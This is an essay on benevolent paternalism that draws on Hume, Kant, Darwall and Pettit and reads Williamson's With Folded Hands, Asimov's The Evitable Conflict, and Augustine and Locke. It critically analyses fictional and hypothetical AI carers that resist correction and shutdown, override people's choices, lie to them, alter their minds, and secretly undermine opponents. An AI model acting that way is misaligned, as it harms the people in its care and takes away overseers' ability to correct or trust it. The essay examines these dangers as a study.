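# Benevolent paternalism: when care for the weak is not checked by relations among equals

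## What paternalism is and why equality is thought to restrain it

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or deciding for them, for their own good and without their consent. The usual model is a parent who takes matches away from a small child. Governments act paternalistically when they make adults wear seat belts, as do doctors when they hide a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress. The phrase "benevolent paternalism" emphasizes that whoever interferes cares about the other person.

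Philosophers have long argued about when such interference is justified. A narrower question is what stops a kind and powerful person from interfering. Most people let other adults make their own mistakes. If they do so only because other adults can fight back or withdraw their help, someone who looks after much weaker people lacks that reason to leave them alone.

### Care, autonomy and paternalism

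In this report, caring for someone means looking after them for their own sake. This excludes a farmer who fattens a pig for his own benefit. The carer may be a parent, a nurse, a government or a machine, and may look after one person or a whole population.

People have autonomy when they govern their own lives by their own choices and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides its requirements into competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which is roughly acting on desires that are really one's own. Few people, if any, reach ideal autonomy, but most adults have basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for themselves. This status is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Young children lack it, which is why a parent may take matches away from them.

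Gerald Dworkin gives a much-used definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented, and X's only reason is a belief that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. A single act of this kind is an override. It need not involve force, since lying and withholding information also count as interference, and Y need not object or even notice. For example, a doctor who prescribes a placebo overrides the patient even if the patient goes home content.

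Dworkin admits that it is sometimes hard to say what counts as paternalism. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband, it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. Hidden influence is even harder to classify. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level forbids nothing, yet many of the students would not know why they had chosen salad. Dworkin considers a test that asks whether the person would reject the influence on learning of it, and whether it would then stop working.

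Paternalists also differ in how far they would go. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time or common language to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and would then let him cross if he insists. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Paternalists disagree separately about which mistakes to correct. Weak paternalists correct only errors of fact, such as a man's belief that he will float down from a high window. Strong paternalists correct values too, and would restrain a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

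### Exchange and standing

"Reciprocity" can mean two things in this debate. In reciprocity of exchange, each side can return benefits or harms, so each has a practical reason to treat the other well. Examples are neighbours who lend each other tools and two states that could each ruin the other. In reciprocity of standing, each side has the authority to make claims on the other and to hold the other to account, whether or not it can enforce those claims. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, describes this as "the reciprocal authority of both parties". A prisoner, for example, has standing against a guard despite having almost nothing to trade.

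David Hume thought that justice depends on something close to exchange. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and tests the claim by changing the circumstances. He says that people would never have invented property if goods were unlimited, and that nobody respects it after a shipwreck. He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. The laws of humanity would bind humans to give these creatures "gentle usage", but humans would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". The creatures could hold no rights or property, and humans' compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on how they treated them.

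Hume writes mainly about property, and the danger he has in mind is greed, with the weak having to give up whatever the strong covet. Paternalism is a different danger because the strong party wants nothing for itself. Hume comes closer to it when he supposes that everyone cares as much for others as for themselves. Justice would again have no use, he writes, because people would trust all their interests to one another's discretion. Hume keeps this case separate from that of the strong and the weak, but together the two describe a kind carer with helpless charges. On his account, the charges would hold their choices, like their goods, at the carer's discretion.

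One of his own examples gives some reason to doubt that people stay gentle once justice no longer restrains them. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls Indians "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood to them as humans stand to animals, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

Immanuel Kant rejected government founded on benevolence, in which a ruler treats his subjects as a father treats his children. In *On the common saying*, a 1793 essay better known as "Theory and Practice", he holds that nobody may force their own idea of happiness on another person. Under a paternal government, subjects would wait passively for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and would depend on his kindness for him to want them happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler means well,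 because it suspends the subjects' entire freedom and leaves them without rights.

Kant gives two arguments for this. The first is that no general law can rest on happiness, because people disagree about what happiness is and their circumstances change. This argument would lose much of its force against a ruler who knew exactly what would make each subject happy. The second would keep its force even then, because it holds that right concerns only how each person's freedom can fit with everyone else's, not happiness.

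Kant allows that equality before the law is consistent with the greatest inequality in wealth and in physical or mental powers. His head of state may coerce everyone, and nobody may coerce him, yet he has a duty to make only laws that a whole people could agree to. If his laws threaten the people's happiness, they "can do nothing but obey". So Kant sets a limit on the strong that the weak cannot enforce, which leaves open why a ruler would keep to it. He also excluded women, servants and labourers from full citizenship, so the laws protected them but they had no vote on those laws.

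### Caring for someone and respecting their claims

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall finds the same limit in private life. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, starts with parents who insist that a small child eat a healthy food. They can legitimately treat her protests only as evidence about her welfare. He then imagines the daughter visiting in middle age, when her parents urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. They take into account how much making her own choices adds to her well-being, and still conclude that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly mistaken, but that their main fault is a lack of respect. They fail to recognise her authority to demand, "within certain limits", that they let her choose for herself, and attending more carefully to her welfare would not correct that failure.

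*Levinas, Darwall, and Løgstrup on second-personal ethics* (Stern 2019) describes another of Darwall's examples, in which someone is standing on your foot. He might step off because your pain is bad, in which case you matter to him only as the place where the pain is. Or he might step off because you have the authority to require it of him.

The difference matters when one interference would prevent another. Suppose that if you interfere with Ann, Bob will be so shocked that he leaves Carl alone. If interference is simply a bad thing to be minimized, you have no reason to prefer either course, since one interference happens either way. If Ann has a claim against you, you must leave her alone, even though Bob will then interfere with Carl.

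Stern draws an objection from the Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup. Doing something because another person has demanded it looks like the wrong motive for a moral act. One should get off someone's foot because it hurts them. That seems right about the foot, where the pain is reason enough, but the objection works less well for the broccoli. The parents have concluded that their daughter's welfare favours pressing her to eat it, and her claim to decide is the main reason left against doing so.

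For Darwall, the parents' licence ends because their daughter has grown up, however much wiser than her they may be. A competent adult keeps her authority no matter how far the carer surpasses her, whereas on Hume's view relative strength matters more than nearly anything else, so a carer who became much stronger would owe less. Darwall concedes that competence cannot be all that matters, since people also owe respect to the wishes of children and of people with mental disabilities.

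Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican theory of freedom, objects to the kindly carer's power even before the carer has overridden anyone's choice. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove, replace or misrepresent one of a person's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not that power is used. In Mounk's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he gives the Roman example of a slave whose master is gentle, lets him do almost anything, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Nobody interferes with this slave, but he is still unfree because he acts by the master's permission. Pettit sees the same kind of unfreedom in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it had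 the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

Pettit asks that people have enough security to look one another in the eye, without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. This does not require equal strength or the ability to retaliate alone, because law provides much of this security, and social norms and the prospect of ostracism can also restrain the rich and powerful. But a carer stronger than the courts and indifferent to what anyone thought of it would escape these checks too.

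According to Pettit, such a carer could not end its domination by promising never to use its power, because it would still have that power. He contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which is ranking as another person's inferior. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a stronger party could presumably end subordination by refusing to exercise or endorse its power.

### The argument and its disputed premise

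These positions make it possible to state the worry about kind carers step by step.

1. A carer wants the cared-for person's life to go well, and people sometimes choose what makes their lives go worse.
2. In those cases, the carer has a reason to override.
3. Between equals, respect for the other person's choices usually defeats that reason.
4. Respect for a person's choices depends on that person's power to return benefit or harm.
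5. Some carers neither need the people in their care nor have anything to fear from them.
6. So nothing restrains such a carer from overriding whenever it judges that this would do the person good.

Premise 4 is the disputed one. It could be a claim about what people owe one another, which would put it close to Hume's view and make it one that Kant and Darwall reject. It could also be a claim about what actually moves people, which might be true even if Kant and Darwall are both right about duty. The daughter may have every right to refuse the broccoli, and her parents may give up only because she might stop visiting. No analysis of respect can rule that out. Testing the claim about motives requires evidence of how carers behave when nobody can challenge them.

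Human carers seldom fit premise 5 for long, since parents grow old and may need their children, and rulers need taxes and soldiers. A sufficiently capable AI might fit it permanently, like the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*. Language models learn from human writing, and may absorb from it both the benevolence people show one another and their respect for one another's choices. But a later and stronger system might need nothing from any human, and its respect might not last without the rough equality in which people learned it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) quotes this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and argues that people should not want to be pets, even with a friendly owner.

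### Four grounds of restraint

Premise 4 allows only one reason to hold back, but writers on paternalism generally recognise more. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes the argument that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an earlier essay with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, finds two similar arguments in Mill, one utilitarian and the other based on the absolute value of free choice.

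From here on, this report uses a finer classification than either author proposes. It divides the reasons that depend on consequences into three, because a carer's growing power and knowledge affect them differently: the trouble resistance causes, the carer's ignorance, and the value of choosing as part of welfare. The fourth ground of restraint is the person's authority over their own life.

Take a woman who wants to make a climb that carries a 1% risk of death. On the scale the carer uses, her life counts 1,000 and the climb 5. Stopping her avoids an expected loss of 10 and costs her the 5, so it gains 5. More generally, a carer who goes by the sum stops the climb when

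*pL* − *c* − *r* − *v* > 0,

where *p* is the risk of death, *L* the worth of her life, *c* the worth of the climb, *r* what her resistance would cost the carer, and *v* the worth to her of making the choice herself.

If the climber would resist by struggling, complaining to others and no longer cooperating, and this counts 8 against stopping the climb, the total is −3 and the carer holds back. This is the restraint that premise 4 describes. A wide enough gap in power removes it, because a carer strong enough to be unaffected by the resistance stops the climb.

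Ignorance works differently. Suppose that resistance does not affect the carer's decision, but the carer cannot tell whether the climb is worth 5 or 25 to the climber and thinks the two equally likely. The average value, 15, is more than the expected loss of 10, so the carer lets her go. A better-informed carer would let her go with more confidence if it discovered that the true figure was 25, but would stop her if it discovered that the figure was 5. Knowledge does not always lead to more overriding, but it can lead a carer to stop someone it would have let go when uncertain.

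Choosing may also be good for the climber in itself. As Dworkin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a person's good includes making their own decisions, whether an override leaves them better off is no longer a simple matter of fact. He quotes Mill's remark that a man's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". Suppose choosing is worth 6. Stopping the original climb now comes to −1, so even an all-powerful, fully informed carer would allow it. At a 2% risk, though, stopping the climb gains 15 before the 6 is subtracted, so the carer stops it. The carer intervenes once the risk exceeds 1.1%. When choosing is weighed as one good among others, as Darwall's broccoli parents had already weighed it, it protects the climber where the stakes are low but not where they are high.

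The formula does not include who has the authority to decide. If the decision belongs to the climber, doubling the risk does not give the carer the right to make it for her. The carer may still warn her, argue with her, and even stop her long enough to find out whether she understands the danger, as a soft paternalist would at Mill's bridge.

Dworkin notes that Kantian objections to paternalism are often absolute. But many people who would let the climber run a 2% risk would find it hard to stand by at 50%. He also describes a justification based on autonomy itself, that restricting a person's choices now can preserve their capacity to choose later. Mill argued this way against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The climber's carer could use the same argument, since death would end the climber's capacity to choose, and could then extend it to almost anything that might shorten her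 life.

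## Williamson's With Folded Hands

*With Folded Hands*, a novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson, appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. In it, robots take over one human planet after another out of kindness. Williamson worked out in detail what a powerful carer might do if nobody could resist it, though a story cannot show how one would really behave. He left room for disagreement about which of the carer's faults did the damage.

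### From free trial to surgery

Underhill sells androids, which are large and rather stupid household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers. One day he finds a new showroom full of small black robots that call themselves humanoids. Their Prime Directive, displayed on the sign, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain called Central, on the distant planet Wing IV, controls them all.

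The humanoids start with a free trial in every home. In exchange for permanent service, they ask the owner to sign over all his property, which one of them describes to Underhill as "merely a legal formality". When he says he would rather run his own business, it tells him, "You have no choice, really." One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank stops lending to Underhill and forces him into bankruptcy. By then humanoids staff the bank and assist the judges, and one of them drives the bulldozer that knocks down his agency.

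Underhill's wife, Aurora, has meanwhile accepted the trial, and at first she is delighted. A humanoid cooks, cleans, does her hair and gives their daughter Gay music lessons. Others rebuild the house with doors that only they can open. When Underhill asks for door knobs so that he can get into the bathroom by himself, the humanoids tell him that human beings no longer need to open doors.

The humanoids then prohibit more and more. Aurora may not cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They take away her needles, her car and her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Finally they take her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. Her son Frank loses his football, skates and pocketknife. He runs away, and a humanoid brings him back. When Underhill asks bitterly whether he may have wooden blocks, a humanoid answers that wood is too hard and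 can splinter, and offers plastic ones.

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, is the inventor of the humanoids. *Men and Machines* (Silverberg, 1968) reprints his long confession to Underhill, which describes what he found when he toured Wing IV under their rule. The humanoids had banned science and most active sports, rationed alcohol, supervised sex and put every means of suicide out of reach. Sledge began investigating only after a stranger broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids rushed the man to an operating room. He came out with "a pale silly grin" and no memory of the attack, whispering that he liked the humanoids because they existed to make men happy. They told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the directive.

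Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon meant to destroy Wing IV by starting a nuclear reaction in its seas. They fire it, but the humanoids across the alley keep working. One of them breaks in and explains that they have known about the project all along. The humanoids let Sledge finish because they wanted his new source of energy, which will allow them to serve people forever.

Sledge collapses. The next day he is cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head, and has forgotten that he invented anything. The humanoids say they removed a brain tumour that gave him hallucinations, including "an irrational belief that he did not like the Prime Directive". Underhill knows they are lying. On the drive home he assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left to do.

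### How guarding displaced obeying

The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to obey and to guard, but does not rank these duties. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, compares it with the Three Laws of Robotics in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), which are ranked. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. Stoddard thinks the humanoids follow the same ranking in practice, and that their duty to guard in effect "authorizes them to take away all meaningful human freedom of choice".

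The humanoids never stop obeying altogether. When Sledge collapses, one of them ignores Underhill's order to fetch a doctor because it is not allowed to help Sledge, but it agrees once Underhill asks for the doctor on his own behalf. Yet it will not let him work his own bathroom taps, because somebody might try to drown himself. How far the humanoids obey therefore depends on how much risk counts as harm, and if any risk counts, they obey only when they have no objection.

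Of all orders, the humanoids are least likely to obey one to stop guarding people. When Underhill first finds a humanoid in his kitchen, he tells it to get out. It answers that his wife, Aurora, has accepted the trial and that it cannot leave unless she requests it. Later Aurora, in tears, asks whether they can ever be rid of the humanoids, and one replies that its function is to serve all men forever. A carer with a duty to prevent every harm it can has to refuse such a request, because people would come to harm once it had gone.

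The humanoids become less polite as they gain control. When Underhill drives through a stop light, one tells him that it will "merely request" that he drive safely "during this temporary emergency", which will end when every car has a humanoid driver. After the attack on Wing IV, another says that it is now "necessary" for him to accept total service. Their aim has not changed. Sledge admits that he planned ways of introducing the service "with a minimum of confusion and opposition", which suggests that the free trials and signatures were meant to reduce resistance. Of the four grounds of restraint, the humanoids seem to have recognised only the difficulty of overcoming resistance, which no longer held them back once they had control.

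### Why nobody could correct them

Sledge had good reasons for protecting the humanoids from human interference. His discovery had led to a war that killed almost everything on Wing IV. He then set out to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime, and had to flee from politicians and soldiers who wanted unrestricted machines to loot other planets. So he designed Central to protect its directive from "any human meddling".

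But Sledge gave Central no way to tell misuse from correction. A warlord who wants an army and an inventor who regrets his mistake are both human beings trying to change the directive. When Sledge went to the tower to rewrite the directive so that people could risk their lives if they pleased, the humanoids overpowered him and told him he had become as dangerous as any other man.

Sledge had also built in an exemption for himself. The humanoids were not to touch him, enter the place where he lived, or help or hinder him unless he asked. This is the nearest thing to a right that anyone has in the story, and for years it works. When the humanoids capture him on one of his expeditions against Wing IV, they alter his companions' minds but let him go. However, they override the exemption whenever he threatens the directive because, as one explains, the injunction to respect his freedom is "subordinate".

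The exemption can also be cruel. As Sledge lies gasping on the floor, the humanoid beside him will not help, because the danger to the directive has passed and it may no longer interfere with him. To get treatment he has to accept total service, and the treatment includes the operation on his brain. Sledge had provided for people whom the humanoids must leave entirely alone and people whom they look after entirely, but not for anyone who wants help only with a bad heart.

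Each attempt to resist makes the next one harder. The humanoids learned from the gunman about the screen that had hidden him, and used that knowledge to shield Central from Sledge's weapon. They also treat opposition as a sign of incompetence. One tells Underhill that his attempt to break the Prime Directive proves he lacks "discrimination of good and evil". By that reasoning, no objection to the directive could count against it.

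Sledge might have let a large body of people change the directive by agreement. But he had lost faith in people by then, and the politicians he was running from might well have taken control of such a body. Any arrangement that lets people correct a powerful machine carries some risk that they will misuse it. Sledge removed that risk by making the directive unchangeable, and later found that he needed to change it himself.

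### The bomb and the crib

Asked about the story's origins in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson first mentioned the atomic bomb. He wrote the story just after the Second World War, out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results. He had also kept a fragment of an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat and radiation that would hurt a man. The fragment made him think that people are inferior to machines in many ways, and he decided that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive".

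Williamson said he saw only much later how much the story owed to his childhood. He spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of kidnappers, mountain lions and scorpions. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it when he needed to get out and crawl. He called the crib "a psychological prison" and traced his deep distrust of benevolent protection to it. He said he had felt trapped by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

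This explanation is better evidence of what the story meant to Williamson than of how the crib affected him. He can't have remembered much from that age, and he arrived at the explanation in his seventies, long after two years of psychoanalysis. His mother was also right about the danger, since scorpions crawled on the mud floor. Protecting a toddler from scorpions is about as strong a case for paternalism as there is. Williamson gave the toddler's grievance to adults, who are much more justified in holding it.

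Williamson also did not think that protection is always wrong. He agreed with McCaffery's suggestion that the humanoids could stand for anything protective that ends up confining people, from seat belts to families, but he also told McCaffery that total freedom can be as destructive as total control.

### A poor idea of welfare, or no say?

One diagnosis is that the humanoids have a poor idea of welfare. They care about bodily safety and the absence of distress, and miss nearly everything else that makes a life good. A truly intelligent carer would understand why people paint and climb mountains, and would let them. In the climber's sum, the humanoids set the worth of the climb and of choosing it at zero and give her resistance no weight, so the smallest risk of death is enough to stop her.

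Much of the story supports this. On his tour, Sledge is horrified by the "utter futility" of people sitting idle because they have nothing worth doing. Underhill protests that smothering people with care does not make them happy. Both complaints are about how badly the humanoids' wards are living, and a carer who gave Aurora back her kitchen and her novels would answer much of them.

It is less clear that more intelligence would produce such a carer. The humanoids are intelligent enough to outwit everyone who opposes them, and they can see that Aurora is crying. They use their intelligence to carry out the directive and never consider whether it describes a good life. Caring about happiness does not make them better carers either, because surgery can replace whatever pleasure a climber loses when they close the mountain. A humanoid would reopen the mountain only if it had an idea of welfare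 that surgery cannot satisfy, in which it matters that people do things and that the wishes they act on are their own.

On another diagnosis, it would not have been enough for Sledge to reach the relays and rewrite the directive well. Aurora could cook, Frank could play football and climbers could climb, but only by permission, like Pettit's slave with the gentle master. If the humanoids later forbade climbing, nobody could appeal. Sledge, who began by wanting to save "men from themselves", would alone have decided how much freedom the people of every planet should have.

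Someone who blames the humanoids' idea of welfare could reply that having a say is part of a good life, so a carer who fully understood welfare would give people a say. This reply is fair if the carer gives people the power to overrule it, including on what is good for them. If the carer keeps the final decision, people have a say only as long as it approves of the results.

People's lack of a say looks like the deeper fault, because it explains why the other fault lasts. Kind people are often wrong about what is good for others, and they find out when the others complain, refuse or leave. The humanoids receive many complaints, from Aurora's tears to an attempted murder, but treat them as conditions to cure. If people could have dismissed the humanoids, or even amended their instructions, they could have quickly fixed the problem with the sweets.

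Neither diagnosis quite explains the case of Gay, who had dreamed of being a great musician. She gives up the violin, though nobody forbids it, because the humanoids who teach her play so well that practising seems no use. She might have recovered, as people still run races in a world with cars. But a humanoid that wanted to spare her feelings would have had to deceive her, for her own good, about how well it could play.

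### Asimov's hidden rulers

Three years after Williamson's story, Isaac Asimov imagined machines that rule by concealment in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052 four computers, called the Machines, run the economies of the world's four regions under the Three Laws. When small errors begin to appear, Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, asks the Machines about them. They answer, "The matter admits of no explanation" (quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*).

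The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. They take money and influence away from members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. The Machines have extended the law against harming a human being to cover humanity as a whole. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are weakening their opponents and keeping the reason secret.

Hardly anyone in Asimov's story is worse off under the Machines. They keep the peace and manage resources better than people did, and the executives they harm lose only some money and power. If the humanoids' only fault were a poor idea of welfare, Asimov's story should contain little to worry about. Yet Byerley is appalled that mankind has lost its say in its own future. LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict* recounts Calvin's answer that people never understood the social and economic forces that ruled their lives,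 and that now at least something that does understand them is looking after humanity.

Her answer leaves out that the Machines, unlike a famine or a slump, single out the people who want to take control back. Over time people can learn how famines and slumps happen and gain some control over them. The Machines act in secret, so most people do not even know that there is anything to object to, whereas the humanoids' wards at least know who is in charge.

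Stoddard reads both stories as arguments about government. Asimov's robots resemble state agencies as American liberals of the time saw them, obedient servants of a voting public. Williamson's resemble economic regulation as conservatives saw it, destroying freedom in the name of public welfare. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the Machines seem more accountable than they are, since voters can replace a government, while even an elected Co-ordinator cannot get a direct answer from a Machine.

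### Happy after surgery

Underhill realises that the story about the tumour is false, but the narrator grants that after the surgery "it was true that Sledge was happy now". If a carer should be judged by how happy people are, the operation is a success, and it is quicker than giving Sledge a life he would have liked.

Parents who take matches from a child usually rely on a different standard, that the child will one day be glad they did. The humanoids' surgery meets this standard too. Afterward, the gunman likes the humanoids, and Sledge says that whoever designed them, "they're pretty wonderful". But their approval isn't evidence that the humanoids treated them well, because the humanoids would have produced it either way. A grown child's approval is better evidence because the child might not give it. Williamson, for example, understood as an old man that his mother meant well, but still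 called the crib a prison.

Counting only what people wanted before the carer changed them would rule out the gunman's operation, which he would plainly have refused, but it would also rule out some justified treatment. A man in a deep depression may fight his doctors and be sincerely grateful when he recovers, though his gratitude, like Sledge's, is partly a result of the treatment. His case seems different because he can learn what the doctors did, compare it with his earlier life, and condemn them if he thinks they were wrong. The humanoids took away the memories Sledge would have needed to do this, and lied to him about the rest.

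A person's approval can mislead even when nobody has operated on their brain. Underhill says he is perfectly happy because he is terrified of the operating room. Aurora's early enthusiasm was sincere, and she had seen what the humanoids could do, but she could not take her approval back. This matters for anyone who judges care by whether the person receiving it accepts it.

Readers of the sequel, *The Humanoids*, have to judge this kind of approval for themselves. Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a tragic ending in which the humanoids would acquire psychic powers and brainwash everyone, told from the viewpoint of people who now believed they were happy. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had become interested in research on such powers at Duke University and suggested that humans use them to defeat the robots instead.

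The novel, published as a book in 1949, has a less clear outcome for either side. Clay Forester, a physicist, joins a band of psychic rebels and tries to destroy the humanoids' new brain, but fails. The humanoids then treat him against his will. When he wakes thirty years later, he no longer sees any reason to oppose them.

Williamson thought this ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and said that no two of about fifty newspaper reviewers read it the same way. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* finds the novel more hopeful than the original story. Stoddard thinks it can be read either as a real endorsement of the humanoids or as grim irony, like the end of George Orwell's *1984*. Forester may now understand something he was too angry to see before, but he would feel just as sure of it if the humanoids had only damaged his judgement.

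## Christian neighbour love: from Augustine's use of force to Løgstrup's limit on helping

After their operations, the patients in Williamson's story praise the humanoids who overrode them. Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, appealed to similar praise in *Letter 93* (AD 408). He supported laws that pressed members of a rival church to become Catholics, and he reported that the converts now thanked God for those laws.

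Christianity is a non-reciprocal tradition. It asks people to love their neighbours as themselves, and even to love their enemies, without requiring anything in return. If people respect others' choices only because those others can help or harm them, such a tradition should give the weak plenty of care but little protection from care they don't want. Christian writers have in fact used neighbour love both to justify overriding people's choices and to forbid it.

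### Augustine and the grateful converts

The Donatists shared most Catholic beliefs but had broken with the Catholics over a bishop of Carthage, claiming that the men who ordained him had surrendered sacred books. Some Donatists attacked Catholics, and once they beat the bishop of Bagai with boards from his altar and stabbed him in the groin.

Augustine at first wanted only a limited law. In *Letter 185*, he recalls that he and some colleagues planned to ask the emperor to fine Donatist clergy in districts where Catholics had suffered violence, which would have protected Catholics without forcing anyone to become one. The emperor instead outlawed the sect, with fines for its members and exile for its clergy. Augustine came to defend this wider law partly on paternalistic grounds, because he thought it saved the Donatists themselves from damnation.

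Augustine originally held that nobody should be coerced into the Church, since force would turn open heretics into pretended Catholics. He writes that his colleagues changed his mind by pointing to towns, including his home town, that had become Catholic out of fear and now detested Donatism. His main objection to force had been that it would produce false converts, so evidence of sincere ones was enough to remove it.

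Augustine compares a Donatist to a man delirious with fever who is running to his death. A friend would have the man seized and bound, and the man would be grateful once he recovered. Other Donatists admitted that the Catholics were right but remained in their own church out of habit, and he compares them to people in a deadly sleep who need to be shaken awake. In his letter to Boniface, a Roman officer, he imagines two men who do not believe a warning that their house is certain to collapse. He thinks anyone who could drag them out but didn't would deserve to be called cruel.

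Augustine also appeals to God's example. Christ threw Paul to the ground and blinded him before teaching him. In a parable in Luke's Gospel, a householder with empty places at his feast tells his servants to go out to the roads and "compel them to come in".

Augustine thought that fear made people examine a question they had been avoiding, and that they then accepted the truth willingly. He did not believe that force alone could make anyone good, and he conceded that frightening people without teaching them might look like "a kind of inexcusable tyranny".

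Augustine's comparisons assume what the Donatists denied. A delirious man cannot reason, but Donatist bishops debated with Augustine and his colleagues at a conference in Carthage. The falling house is a better comparison, because the men inside are sane but mistaken. However, Augustine stipulates that the rescuers are absolutely certain and can show the men the ruins afterwards, whereas nobody could show a convert the damnation he had escaped.

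Augustine thought the stakes left little room for any other consideration. If the climber risks eternal torment instead of death, the possible loss is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite value. Augustine argues similarly that if benevolence requires people to rescue others from a falling house to preserve a short life on earth, it must require much more when eternal life is at stake.

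The converts' gratitude is better evidence than Sledge's, since they remembered their old church and could compare it with the new one. But they lived under laws that punished Donatists, and we have their words from Augustine, a bishop who wanted to keep those laws. He admits that most of the remaining holdouts only pretended to conform, but says that many of them later came to believe. That is quite possible, though he could not easily have known who had stopped pretending.

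The thanks deserve more weight when they come from converts who had long wanted to become Catholics but had been afraid of what other Donatists would do to them. The law gave these people a choice that their own side had denied them. The limited law that Augustine first wanted might have given them that choice too.

His letter to Vincentius also bears on whether people refrain from force because they lack power. Vincentius led the Rogatists, a small Donatist splinter group that used no violence. Augustine gives them no credit for this, writing "Power, not will is wanting to you" and adding that nobody calls a wild beast gentle because it lacks teeth and claws. Vincentius had objected that the apostles never asked kings to act against the Church's enemies. Augustine answers that the kings were not yet Christians, which implies that the apostles refrained because they had no Christian rulers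 to ask. That may be unfair to the apostles, but it fits his own church, which called on the emperors once they had taken its side.

### "Love, and do what thou wilt"

Augustine's best-known remark about love, "Love, and do what thou wilt", comes from a sermon on the First Letter of John, which Patheos' *Love, and do what you will* dates to Easter Saturday 407. In the English text, CCEL's *Homily VII*, Augustine is explaining how love can be harsh. A father beats a boy, while a kidnapper caresses one. God the Father and Judas both delivered Christ up to death. Augustine says that only the intention distinguishes such acts, and that from the root of love "can nothing spring but what is good". He later warns his hearers not to suppose that they love a servant just because they do not beat him, and then accuses the people who made the schism of hating love itself.

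The scholar Marie-François Berrouard, quoted by Patheos, stresses that love in this sense may call for mercy as well as severity, and must always take account of persons, situations and times. That would stop a loving father from beating his son when a word would do, but it would not give the son any say. Under Augustine's rule, the test is the state of the father's heart, which the father is in the best position to know. Intention distinguishes the father from the kidnapper, who means to sell the boy, but not good parents from those who press broccoli on their middle-aged daughter, since they love her too. The only restraint on a carer with an entirely good heart would be its own judgement of what helps people.

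### Locke's reply

Christians were still quoting Augustine on "compel them to come in" more than twelve centuries later. Goldie (2010), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, describes how both Protestants and Catholics developed a theory of intolerance in which this text was central. The English philosopher John Locke wrote his reply in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants some toleration.

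Locke begins *Letter Concerning Toleration* by doubting that persecutors act from love. He argues that if they burned people to save their souls, they would do the same to their own friends for fraud and adultery, which endanger the soul more than a sincere disagreement about worship does. But they leave those sins alone. This is a good test of a carer's sincerity, because it checks whether the carer overrides people wherever its stated reason applies, or only where doing so also gains their obedience. However, some carers would pass, such as the humanoids, who guard everyone from everything without favouritism.

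Locke then argues that saving souls is not the state's job, even if rulers have good motives. God has given nobody the authority to compel others in religion. People cannot give a ruler that authority either, because nobody can believe something just because a ruler orders it. Locke adds that fines and prisons can make people attend church but cannot convince them, and that worship without belief does not please God. Finally, he argues that even if force could change minds, the world's rulers disagree about religion and at most one can be right. Most people would then have to follow their rulers to damnation, and a person's salvation would depend on where he was born.

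Locke's claim that force cannot convince is the easiest of his arguments to attack. Jonas Proast, an Oxford churchman, granted that punishment does not persuade anyone directly, but said that it can jolt people into reconsidering beliefs they have merely inherited. Augustine had said much the same. According to Goldie, some modern interpreters think that Locke never found a convincing answer, though he tried in two more long letters. A carer that could change minds directly, as the humanoids do with surgery, would not need Proast's defence of fines.

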